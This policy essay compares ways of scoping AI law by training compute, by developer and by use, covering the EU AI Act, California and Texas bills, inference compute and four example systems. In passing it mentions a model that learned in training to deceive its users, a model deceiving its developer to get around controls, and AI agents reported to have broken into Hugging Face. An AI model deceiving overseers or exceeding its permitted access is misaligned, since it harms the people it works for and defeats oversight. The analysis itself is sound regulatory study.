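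The main advantage of a company-based law is that it can cover dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method from a foreign government, or overlook an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below a compute threshold, or combine a capable agent with a weaker model that can provide dangerous information about biology. A company-based law also doesn't have to define a "new" model, because it could require the developer to disclose at regular intervals any major new abilities it has found.

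This test is easy to apply, since Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of US frontier developers at five to ten, and legislators can follow a company's accounts more easily than its training methods. A company might still try to avoid the test by moving spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few developers an attempt would be obvious.

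A more serious weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They recommend making critical infrastructure harder to attack, because strict controls on who may possess a model could threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They also don't try to cover narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims.

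Maldonado would keep the focus on models but replace fixed compute thresholds with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which the US government's testing centre would update. This would deal better with capable models trained with little compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that under such a definition, developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one brings regulation. Independent tests would reduce that incentive, but they come too late to govern the training run.

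### By use

The high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act apply whatever a model's size. They cover safety components used in supplying electricity, water or gas, among other critical services, and AI in products that an outside body has to check before sale, including many medical devices. Suppliers must manage the risks, test accuracy and robustness, keep records and make human oversight possible. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

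A use test directs inspection to the places where AI systems act on the world, and it can catch even a tiny controller. But it works badly for dangers that arise before anyone uses the system or that users cannot see. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model that has learned in training to deceive people. Its users would have little chance of noticing and might be its victims.

They also argue that use-based rules can cost more than rules for developers, because many more organisations have to comply. Their main example is HB 1709, which Texas considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and all business users except small ones to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to jobs or services. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm decides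 who sees the advertisement.

Compliance can cost more in total when it falls on many businesses than when it falls on a few developers, even if each business pays far less. Hypothetically, if ten developers each spent $5 million a year, the total would be $50 million. If 20,000 businesses each spent $20,000 a year, it would be $400 million.

The social media example is a good objection to the bill's very broad wording but a weaker objection to use-based rules in general. The FDA's class for insulin dosing controllers, for example, covers one kind of device with known hazards and could never include a job advertisement. The drawback of a narrow list is that legislators have to foresee which uses will be dangerous, which is fairly easy for insulin dosing but much harder for a general-purpose agent.

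### The gap over inference compute

Inference compute is the computation a model uses while it answers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU threshold, the former US order and the UK's emerging rules all leave it out. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ if the developer lets it reason for longer or make repeated attempts. The hundredfold difference is illustrative rather than measured.

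Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1 and the smaller o1-mini, which appeared in September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed. OpenAI trained both to reason before answering. O1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

Adding inference to the training total wouldn't close the gap. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 2 × 37 billion operations to generate one token. If an attacker has it make 1,000 attempts of a million tokens each, the computation is

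2 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 7.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is about 0.002 per cent of the training compute, so the total hardly changes even if the extra attempts turn a failed attack into a successful one. A combined total would mostly measure how widely the model is used. If 100 million people each had the model write 10,000 tokens a day, a year's use would take about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the EU threshold, even though nobody had obtained a more dangerous answer than before.

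A law could instead require developers to test a model with as much inference compute as a determined user could afford. This works for models the law covers, but those below its threshold would never be tested. Regulators could also supervise the companies that run models for customers. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict this kind of use, and found that major providers already had the basic technology for fifteen. None was adequate against a government that runs the model itself, and providers' controls stop working when people run an open-weight model on their own computers.

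Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, people may be able to get them only on large computing clusters, which governments could monitor. Monitoring large clusters would help little against the 1,000 attempts in the example, which need only a tiny fraction of such a cluster's capacity.

### Four cases

| System | Compute test | Developer test | Use test |
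|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump controller | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Fleet of 300,000 home batteries | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Below the thresholds, but the EU could still designate it | Not covered by the state laws | Covered only in a listed use |
| Frontier model in a sandbox | Covered if its training compute is high enough | Covered if the company qualifies | Usually not covered yet |

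The insulin pump controller is far below any compute threshold. Even if a network with 10,000 parameters had learned from a billion examples, the usual formula would give only 6 × 10¹³ operations, less than a hundred-billionth of the EU figure. Its maker is also unlikely to train frontier models. But medical device rules apply to the controller because of what it does to a patient, whether or not its software counts as AI. That includes the many insulin controllers that are equations engineers wrote by hand, which the AI Act might not cover.

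**The battery fleet** could shift 3,000 MW at once, but no test clearly covers it. The AI Act applies to safety components in the supply of electricity, and the company could argue that a program for charging batteries cheaply has no safety function. A regulator could reply that the program's failure would endanger people. Even if the regulator won, an assessment of one 10 kW battery might not account for the whole fleet. A threshold based on the equipment would suit this case better than one based on the model. For example, a grid regulator could apply stricter rules to anyone whose software can shift more than 100 MW with one command, a threshold the company would reach at 10,000 homes.

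DeepSeek-V3 is below the EU threshold by a factor of three and the state thresholds by a factor of thirty. The Commission could still designate it because of its test results or its number of business users. Under the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, the result would depend on how much DeepSeek spends on research in a year. A hospital that built the model into a medical device would bring that device under the use rules, but a criminal who downloaded the model would ignore them. A finding in a bill before the Illinois General Assembly states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may need further legislation.

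**The sandboxed frontier model** is the case compute tests are meant for, but whether they cover it depends on the exact threshold. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5's training compute was above the EU threshold but below the one in California and Illinois. A model can be among the most capable of its time without being a "frontier model" in either state. Rules based on how a system is used have little to apply to while the developer is only testing it. Ansari cites legal research that finds the AI Act applies to systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but says that nobody has worked out how to apply the Act's duties to inference.

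California's law covers internal use of models above its threshold, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Catastrophic harm counts, but theft of a model's parameters, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if it does so in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without injuring anyone, so even if the models were above the threshold, OpenAI would have had to report the breach under this definition only if the agents had deceived it in that way.
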